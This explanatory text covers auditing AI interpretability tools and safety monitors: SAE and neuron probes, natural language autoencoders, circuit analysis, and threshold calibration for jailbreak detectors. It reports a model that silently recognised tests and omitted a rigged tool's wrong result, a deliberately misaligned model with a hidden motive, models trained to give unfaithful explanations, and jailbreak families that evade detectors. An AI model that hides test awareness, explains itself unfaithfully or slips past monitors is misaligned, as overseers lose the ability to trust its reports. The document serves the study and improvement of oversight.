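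Adding more candidates makes it easier to select a probe that did well on the validation data by luck, which puts the SAE probes at a disadvantage. But the best SAE probe also did worse on average than the best ordinary probe when the researchers compared the two without this selection step.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that SAE features had a slight advantage. They studied one subject, biological weapons, using several datasets, and took each feature's highest activation over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues later tried this method on a random selection of their own tasks.

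| SAE probe | Ordinary probes | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest strength over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and a weighted average over all tokens | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage came from giving only the SAE probe access to the whole text. The paper reports using 60 tasks, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives these percentages. They fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the comparison depends on a few tasks.

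An auditor who already has labels therefore has little reason to expect an SAE probe to detect better than an ordinary one. Kantamneni and colleagues don't judge SAEs in general by this result. They point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve probes only a little, and that better SAEs might help more. However, eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 showed no statistically significant improvement over time.

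### When a feature stops firing

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes for eight tasks on inputs unlike the training data, such as cartoon characters in place of historical figures or French in place of English. Ordinary probes do badly under such shifts, and the SAE probes often did worse.

To find out why, the researchers examined three tasks on which the SAE probe had done poorly. For each task, one language model labelled eight features and another ranked them by relevance. If irrelevant features were causing the errors, a probe that kept only the most relevant ones should do better on the new data. Cutting eight features to one raised the AUROC by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment and by 0.024 on recognising the phrase "living room". The paper is inconsistent about the third task, recognising politicians. The main text reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task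 needs all eight features, and the appendix describes the pruning as a failure.

Pruning recovered only a small part of the loss even where it helped. Used alone, the "living room" feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", was accurate for English. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one at all, so choosing a different label would not have fixed the problem.

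The ranking also poorly predicted which features would still work after the shift. The feature ranked last, which the labelling model had described as scientific equipment, had an AUROC of 0.65 in French, about the same as the "living room" feature. The difference is too small to be meaningful with only 300 test examples. The result shows that an irrelevant-looking label isn't a safe reason to discard a feature. The test data may also have contained a cue of their own.

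When training and test data share a spurious cue, the benefit of pruning a feature that relies on it can be hidden. Anthropic's researchers removed one suspicious feature from their weapons classifier and retrained it, and performance fell on most of their datasets. They concluded that several of the datasets probably contained the same spurious correlation. A drop in accuracy after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the removed feature was a good one, unless the test data come from a source that lacks the cue.

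### Features chosen by their effects

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success with features. They studied how Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests, and they chose features by their effect on the model's behaviour instead of by how well they separated two sets of texts:

1. Subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction.
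2. In each layer, keep the 10 features whose vectors point most nearly the same way.
3. Estimate how much each of these affects the start of the model's reply, and keep the 20 with the largest effects.
4. Reverse the chosen features and check whether the model now complies with harmful requests.

Step 2 was necessary because without it the estimates often picked irrelevant features that happened to affect the first word of the reply. The paper reports that features found with the full method helped linear probes detect kinds of adversarial prompts absent from their training data.

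This doesn't contradict the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who also found a few tasks on which SAE probes did better. Yeo and colleagues studied only refusal, for which causal selection is unusually easy because anyone can see whether a model refused. The selection method may also matter more than the SAE. Choosing features by the difference between two sets of texts can select for anything that separates the sets, including length and punctuation, while a feature that makes the model refuse is less likely to be an accident of the dataset. To find out whether the SAE itself helps, an auditor would have to compare these features with the refusal direction from step 1, which can be computed without an SAE.

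Yeo and colleagues also conclude that successful jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal features. A detector that flagged prompts only when those features were strong would then miss the attacks that succeed. The researchers found that harm and refusal features are largely separate. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 0.48 in Gemma on their measure, compared with 0.05 for random features, and by 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.19. A jailbreak detector would probably do better if it also used the harm features, since a successful attack should show strong harm features and weak refusal features.

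### Neurons as detectors

An auditor can use a neuron as a detector without a dictionary or labelled examples. Each neuron in a language model has a fixed vector, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the running vector for each token (the residual stream). An auditor can therefore examine both which inputs activate the neuron and what it adds.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in models with public weights to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and the words that the Jacobian lens produced for them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

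Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when the auditor has no labels. They can also help the auditor get labels, by flagging texts for people to review, and the auditor can then train a probe on the results. The reviewers should also look at texts the neuron didn't flag, or the probe will miss the same cases the neuron does. Even if the auditor chose the neuron without labels, measuring its TPR and FPR still takes labelled cases.

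A neuron's description can mislead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. An auditor who found the neuron through the password tool might use it to detect hacking and get flags on Bible study. The neuron's activations are negative in both cases, so a detector that flagged only high positive values would miss both.

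Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that a neuron used as a detector has a false positive rate of 1%. The John neuron, for example, adds only one concept each time, but it would still raise false alarms if used to detect hacking.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) argues that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. One of its examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. On a general sample of text, the tornado responses would hardly affect the neuron's precision as a Colorado detector, but on weather reports they could account for most of its flags.

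A better description of a neuron sometimes removes its apparent errors. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron in an image model that fired for the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed objects. It also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The neuron has poor precision as a fox detector but may be a good detector of pointed objects. Someone can nearly always find a description broad enough to fit the known examples, so the description has to predict the neuron's response to new ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may play a different role in combination with others.

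### Tracing an error to the dictionary or the label

If a feature misses too many cases in an audit, the auditor can first repeat the two tests on texts like those used to label the feature. If the feature passes on those texts and fails only on the audit's texts, as the "living room" feature would, the shift between the two kinds of text is causing the misses.

If it fails on both, labelled examples can distinguish between the other two causes. The auditor ranks the features by how well each separates the examples, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for Italy. If some other feature does well, the dictionary has the concept but the label was on the wrong feature. If no feature does well but an ordinary probe does, the dictionary hasn't isolated the concept. An SAE can have over 100,000 features and some will do well by chance, so the auditor has to confirm the top-ranked feature on new examples.

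DECODE is a tool for making this diagnosis without a set of correct answers. For each feature, three language models write a description independently, and three metrics score the descriptions. A person then works through three stages:

1. Compare pairs of similar features, to see whether they split one concept arbitrarily.
2. For the remaining features, judge whether the descriptions match the texts on which the feature fires.
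3. Where they don't match, decide whether the descriptions missed a pattern or there was no pattern to find.

The order matters because either half of an arbitrary split can pass the second stage on its own. Every feature ends up in one of five categories.

| Category | Source of the error | What it means for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Dictionary | Misses the cases on which the other feature fires |
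| Noisy activation | Dictionary | False alarms with nothing in common |
| Missed syntax | Label | The feature responds to a surface pattern, such as a word ending, that the label omits |
| Missed context | Label | The feature responds to a topic or tone that the label omits |
| Well explained | None found | The label fits the texts on which the feature fires |

Fixing an error in the dictionary requires retraining the SAE or discarding the feature, while fixing an error in the label requires only a new description. Kim and colleagues tried a tool in which experts label a small number of features and a classifier extends their judgements to similar ones. The trial involved three experts and an SAE with 16,384 features, too many to inspect by hand.

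In the toy dictionary B, the vectors for cheating and hard-coding have a cosine of 0.71, so the first stage would probably flag them as a pair. It is less clear whether the split is arbitrary, because hard-coding is a real category and a reviewer could accept the split and change the first label to "cheating other than hard-coding". Either way, an auditor who wants to detect all cheating would need to use both features.

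DECODE relies on agreement between language models, which can share a mistake. Kim and colleagues added the metrics partly for this reason, but language models compute them too. The human reviewer is the main safeguard, but mostly sees texts on which the features fire. Even a "well explained" feature therefore needs a recall test on cases that the auditor found without using it.

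## Errors in written explanations and circuit analyses

A feature's label is a short description that stays the same for every text. Other tools generate a new passage for each activation, or a diagram of the parts of the model that produced an answer. These passages and diagrams are not scores, so the auditor has to define errors before counting them.

Suppose a tool reads one activation from the coding agent and writes that the agent is analysing data, that the results file is called output.csv, and that the agent expects nobody to open it. The auditor can check the task and the file name against the transcript and calculate the share of checkable statements that are false. The transcript doesn't show what the agent expects, which is what the auditor needs to know. The auditor can test that claim indirectly, by finding out whether people who read the tool's output predict the agent's behaviour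 on new tasks better than people who don't. If the output depends on settings the analyst chooses, the auditor can also measure how often two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

In the natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, published in May 2026, the verbalizer puts activations into words and the reconstructor rebuilds them from the words. Their training has two stages:

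1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations without any guesses to copy. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. The smaller the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², the larger the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor also adjusts to reduce the error.

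Researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

The first stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. The reward doesn't depend on readability. The text stays readable because the first stage teaches the verbalizer to write ordinary summaries, and a penalty in the second discourages it from drifting far from them.

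### Why false statements survive the training

A false statement lowers the verbalizer's reward only if it makes the reconstruction worse. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Any of these names indicates that the text is revealing someone's real name, which may be most of the information the reconstructor needs.

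In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the reconstruction depends on an explanation's specific claims by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. On an NLA released for Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't sensitive. In a positive control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

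Dingeto also found private codes in a small artificial setting where the content of every activation was known. These codes were false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on, and a separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored them. Full-sized NLAs may not have this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

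The reconstructor can't reliably check individual sentences either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026, draft) used it as a judge. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim changed to something false, it ranked the original higher 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance. The test covered only 35 cases. It also treats the verbalizer's original text as the true account, but if the claim was already false before the edit, there was no reason for the original to rank higher.

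### Counting the false statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the source text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were accurate roughly 64% of the time and specific details, such as quotes or numbers, 24% of the time. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the NLA named a real historical source in its explanation of a passage about Korean historical records, but the passage didn't mention that source.

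The rates are worse for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of their claims. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time, so an explanation can be informative even when most of its claims are unsupported. The 76–93% figure probably overstates how many claims are false, because a correct claim about the model's plans would also lack support in the source text.

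More training doesn't reduce false or unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved in the NLAs they trained themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant for the Claude models. Good reconstruction, as measured by FVE, is therefore not evidence that the sentences are accurate.

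Rewarding accuracy directly works better. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 training rounds in which a language model rewarded true checkable claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the text became vague. Vagueness can make the share of false statements misleading, since a tool that always wrote "the model is processing text" would make no false statements. The reward also covers only claims that can be checked against the source text, so it may make the file names more accurate without improving the statements about what the agent expects.

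### Looking for independent evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, since these claims were more often true in their tests. Recurrence is limited evidence, though, because neighbouring activations come from the same context and could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake. For findings that mattered, the researchers looked for evidence from outside the NLA.

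Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which the prompt was in English but the response was still in the original language. This is strong corroboration because these examples exist whether or not the NLA is right.

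In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported this. Some explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. An auditor who used a different rule to read the explanations could have reported deception.

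The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. They told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. These cases show that an explanation can lead researchers to a real cause, but successes alone can't show how often explanations mislead.

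### The test-awareness figures for Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the researchers used the NLA to estimate how often the model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. For each transcript, they obtained explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A second language model graded each explanation for signs of test awareness, and they flagged the transcript if any grade was positive. The share of flagged transcripts exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never voiced any suspicion.

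A rule that flags a transcript when any of its 50 explanations is positive magnifies small error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag 4.9% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Two of the researchers checked the grader on 186 explanations and agreed with it on 97%, but that sample is too small to measure an error rate of one in 1,000.

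The figure should therefore be compared with a false-alarm rate for whole transcripts, measured with the same 50-token rule and the same grader. The researchers ran the procedure on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and it flagged two (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the flags reflected the topic. With 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with just over 5% of its transcripts flagged could be no higher than the baseline.

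Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives higher figures of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. These stand out more clearly from the baseline. The summary also gives a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, which is lower than the 4% for Claude Code. This suggests that the baseline may depend on the kind of traffic, so each evaluation needs a baseline from real use that resembles it in task, format and length.

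Some explanations of SWE-bench transcripts include the benchmark's name, but a model can recognise a familiar benchmark's layout without inferring that it is being tested. Devbunova's probes similarly responded to format rather than purpose. A good baseline for SWE-bench would use bug reports from real users in the benchmark's format.

Two further experiments support the measurement but do not settle this question. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were within noise. The rewriting also changed the format, so either the added realism or the new format could explain the fall. In the second experiment, steering the model towards test awareness raised the measure and steering away from it lowered it. Steering adds the idea of a test directly to the activations,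 so this result shows that the NLA can detect the idea when it is there, but is weaker evidence about false alarms.

The procedure also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the procedure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test, because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. An auditor could say that signs of test awareness were more common on SWE-bench Verified than in ordinary use, but not that the model knew it was being tested on 26% of the problems.

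### What a tool adds to the transcript

A tool's explanations may be accurate and still add nothing to what the auditor already knows. Measuring the gain requires a comparison with an equally capable auditor who has the same transcripts but not the tool. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated auditor tried to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. It never had access to the model's training data.

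Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given an NLA's explanations of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with a capable assistant would gain less from the NLA.

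*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether interpretability tools help predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt. A language model reads the transcript and a claim about the effect of an edit, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Except in the baseline, it can also consult an interpretability tool up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing report that several of the tools, including NLAs, did not improve predictions compared with the transcript alone.

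*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that controls how much a model's own explanations reveal about its decision rule. It uses 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input has ten fields, and each rule uses one to four of them. A rule might, for example, combine the level of oversight with the estimated risk of a request. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and some learned to answer without explaining.

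An automated auditor saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. With the ten examples alone, its accuracy was 75.0% for models with no explanation, 73.0% for those with faithful explanations and 75.0% for those with unfaithful ones. The table gives each method's gain over these baselines in percentage points.

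| Method | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to explain its answers | +1.4 | +8.8 | −1.9 |
| Relevance patching | +4.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| Gradients | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Circuit tracing | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| Search for decision rules that fit the ten examples | +2.1 | +3.3 | +3.5 |

Each accuracy has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, so the smallest differences could be noise. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful and did harm when they were not. Gradients and the related method of relevance patching, which estimate how strongly each field influences the decision, helped in all three conditions. Sparse-autoencoder features and circuit tracing brought no reliable gain.

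The table's last row gives results for a program that had no access to the model's activations. It searched for decision rules that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. With unfaithful explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The search relied on the form of the rules, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Even so, the results show that part of a tool's apparent gain can disappear when the baseline makes better use of the same examples.

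Relevance patching helped more in finding the right fields than in predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields an auditor named using F1, which combines the share of named fields that are in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the auditor named. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict decisions, the auditor must also find the cut-off for each field.

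The tools that failed seem to have measured the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that each method assigned to fields. For relevance patching, whether a field was in the rule explained more than half of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, which translates activations into likely output words and also brought no gain, it explained about 2%, while the field's identity explained 47%. These results come from one small model with artificial rules, and the benchmark didn't include NLAs.

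### Whether two analysts would agree

A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that is thought to produce a behaviour. To find one, an analyst scores each connection's importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. This involves many choices for which the literature has no settled answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which was prompted by EU documentation rules, measures how much the conclusion depends on these choices.

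Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, including how to switch off a connection, how to measure the effect and how many connections to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most to the computation and how widely it is spread.

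The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements. If n_c of the N combinations give statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

If six of ten combinations point to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. In Mahale's study it was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the behaviour is in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next most common, that it is in late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale then tried to reduce the disagreement.

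| Control | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Everyone uses the same random seed | 73.1% |
| Everyone switches off connections in the same way | 70.1% |
| Everyone uses the same measure of the effect | 59.4% |
| The statement leaves out the circuit's size | 57.3% |
| The statement leaves out size, and all circuits have the same size | 27.1% |

Even the last figure exceeds the 20% limit Mahale set in advance. It also understates the problem for small circuits, because the average includes circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same statement. For circuits of 2,000 connections or fewer, the flip rate at a given size was between 34% and 58%.

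One possible defence is that different circuits describe the same mechanism in different ways. If so, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits agreed on whether they got an example right 60% of the time, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

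It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.015. The circuits were therefore not interchangeable.

Mahale proposes a decision rule for filing such evidence. The analyst lists every defensible setting with a citation, publishes the program that turns results into statements, and runs every combination of settings. The most common statement is fit to file only if its share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of dissent. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%, so the 41.1% share fails at all three. The analyst also reports the flip rate and how many combinations produced nothing.

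The rule is useful because nobody has to decide which setting is correct. However, a tolerance of 20% is generous. If 80% of many combinations give one statement and 20% give another, two combinations picked at random still disagree 32% of the time. The rule also weights every combination equally, but real analysts tend to use the same popular defaults, so they might agree more often. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

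An auditor can apply the same idea to an NLA, whose verbalizer generates a different text each time it processes an activation. Repeating the analysis with new samples, other tokens and another grader would show how often the conclusion changes.

Analysts can agree on a false conclusion if their tools all make the same mistake. They can also agree just because their circuits are large. Agreement was perfect for Mahale's largest circuits, but it was also perfect for random sets of connections of the same size, because a set that large touches nearly every part of the model. Agreement rates therefore need a random baseline too. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27% for those the methods found and 42% for random ones, so the methods detected something real about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same conclusion.

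## Setting thresholds and probabilities on data like those in deployment

A probe leaves the auditor fewer choices than a circuit analysis does, but one of them, the threshold, can change an audit's conclusion just as easily. The usual rule takes the threshold from the scores of harmless examples:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in the calibration set

Here α is the nominal false positive rate (FPR). For an α of 5%, the rule sets τ so that 95% of the harmless examples score at or below it, and the probe flags anything that scores higher. The rule needs no examples of cheating, so it doesn't measure how much cheating the probe will catch.

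The realized FPR stays near α only if new harmless transcripts get scores like those in the calibration set. Suppose the calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, so the thresholds for 5% and 1% are 1.64 and 2.33. If harmless transcripts score 0.5 higher in deployment, perhaps because users write less formally, 12.6% of them exceed the first threshold and 3.4% exceed the second. These rates are about 2.5 and 3.4 times their targets, so the relative error is larger at the stricter threshold. If cheating transcripts also score 0.5 higher, the AUROC doesn't change and can't be used to detect the shift.

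### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

With 200 harmless examples and an α of 1%, only two examples score above the threshold. Even if all 200 came from deployment traffic, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.1%.

An auditor may want 95% confidence that the true FPR is no higher than α. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the smallest calibration set that allows this. The strictest threshold a set can supply is its highest harmless score. If a share α of all harmless cases would exceed some cut-off, the chance that none of m independent examples exceeds it is (1 − α)^m. Requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives

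m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

The minimum is 59 examples for an α of 5% and 299 for 1%, so 200 examples cannot support a 1% threshold at this level of confidence. The examples must also be independent. Ten transcripts of an agent attempting the same task are closer to one example than to ten. The paper's test on a web-browsing agent had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the rule set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as an FPR of zero would have been misleading.

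*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more general bound. With probability 1 − δ, the true FPR exceeds the nominal one by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). For m = 200 examples and 95% confidence, this is 9.6 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take more than 18,000 examples. The bound is too loose for a 1% threshold, so an auditor does better with the first rule.

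A calibration set that meets the minimum size can still be small enough to push the threshold too high. One test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had 69 harmless calibration cases, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them. The monitor that combined activations with visible text had a realized FPR of only 0.7%, which may help explain why it caught just 64% of the real cases. A larger calibration set could have justified a lower threshold.

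More calibration examples don't help if they come from a different population than the deployment data. In the same paper's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet malicious instructions hidden in their data, 100 harmless cases gave 95% confidence that the activation monitor's FPR was below 8.9%. On new cases it was 18.7%, and two other monitors with a 10% target reached 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred about 0.2% of the time. Both sets used the same agent and code but different user tasks.

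### Thresholds from curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* measures how far thresholds drift when they move from curated prompts to those of real users. It compares four detectors of jailbreaks that use a model's internal computation:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious, and flags unusual patterns.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe prompts.
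- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- The linear probe is trained on MTK's reference prompts.

A fifth detector, the baseline, uses only perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. The researchers ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, then measured the actual FPR on 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

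| Detector | Realized FPR across the four models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2–17.4% |

A detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 27.2% flags 2,720 of every 10,000 harmless prompts instead of the intended 500. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model were above that. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the high FPRs either, since MTK's FPR was lower when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, the FPR was above the intended 5% in 19 of 20 combinations.

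Part of the problem for MTK and the linear probe is that Dolly also supplied some of their harmless reference prompts. The researchers removed the duplicates, but prompts from a source already in the reference data tend to get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. An auditor should therefore not take calibration examples from a source used to train the probe. Avoiding this overlap isn't enough, because GradSafe and perplexity still drifted without using Dolly as reference data.

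The low thresholds also made the detectors look more sensitive than they were. On Vicuna, the linear probe caught 76.5% of attacks on average with the Dolly threshold, but only 40.3% with a threshold from ToxicChat. On Mistral, however, HiddenDetect's Dolly threshold was too strict, and recalibrating raised the detector's average true positive rate (TPR) from 3.7% to 9.4%.

An auditor can calibrate on recent traffic from the system under audit instead of the curated set, but some of that traffic may contain the behavior the auditor is looking for. Suppose 0.5% of transcripts contain cheating and all of these get very high scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the traffic, intended to give a 1% FPR, will flag equal numbers of cheating and harmless transcripts, so the FPR will be about 0.5%. The threshold is stricter than intended and may miss cheating that scores lower. The auditor can correct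 most of this by reviewing the highest-scoring calibration transcripts and removing those that contain cheating.

### Attacks missed after recalibration

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's realized FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%. With these thresholds, its average TPR over twelve attack families was 55% to 74%, depending on the model. But on Llama-3 it caught only one of 500 prompts from the SAA family, a TPR of 0.002, even though its AUROC for that family was 0.918.

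The two figures are compatible. If every SAA prompt scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that 5% of harmless prompts exceed would miss every SAA prompt. If both groups had normally distributed scores with equal spread, the same AUROC would give a TPR of about 63% at that threshold. SAA prompts also have tightly bunched scores on Llama-2, which is why raising the FPR by about two percentage points caught all of them there.

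The released SAA prompts all make the same request, so the researchers also applied the attack to 850 different requests. MTK flagged 11.2% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When the researchers removed only the suffix at the end of each prompt, MTK flagged 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only 6.7% on Vicuna.

Where MTK ranks SAA prompts above most harmless ones, a lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. It would help little with the linear probe on Llama-3, whose AUROC for SAA was 0.586. That probe's scores barely separate SAA prompts from harmless ones, so it needs retraining.

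Detectors can also miss most prompts from families other than SAA. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of the AutoDAN family and 12.4% of DrAttack. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had a TPR below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or higher on that family. With SAA excluded, nine still did, mostly because of the Zulu family.

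A 5% FPR is too high for many uses, so the researchers also set thresholds for 1%. These are the averages over the twelve families on Llama-3:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at a nominal FPR of 5% | TPR at a nominal FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

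MTK has the highest AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. Perplexity catches nearly as many as MTK despite an AUROC not far above chance, because it detects all the SAA prompts while MTK detects none at this threshold. No internal detector on any of the four models had an average TPR above the linear probe's 41.6%. An auditor who chose by AUROC would have picked MTK, the wrong detector for a strict threshold.

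### How reference data change the results

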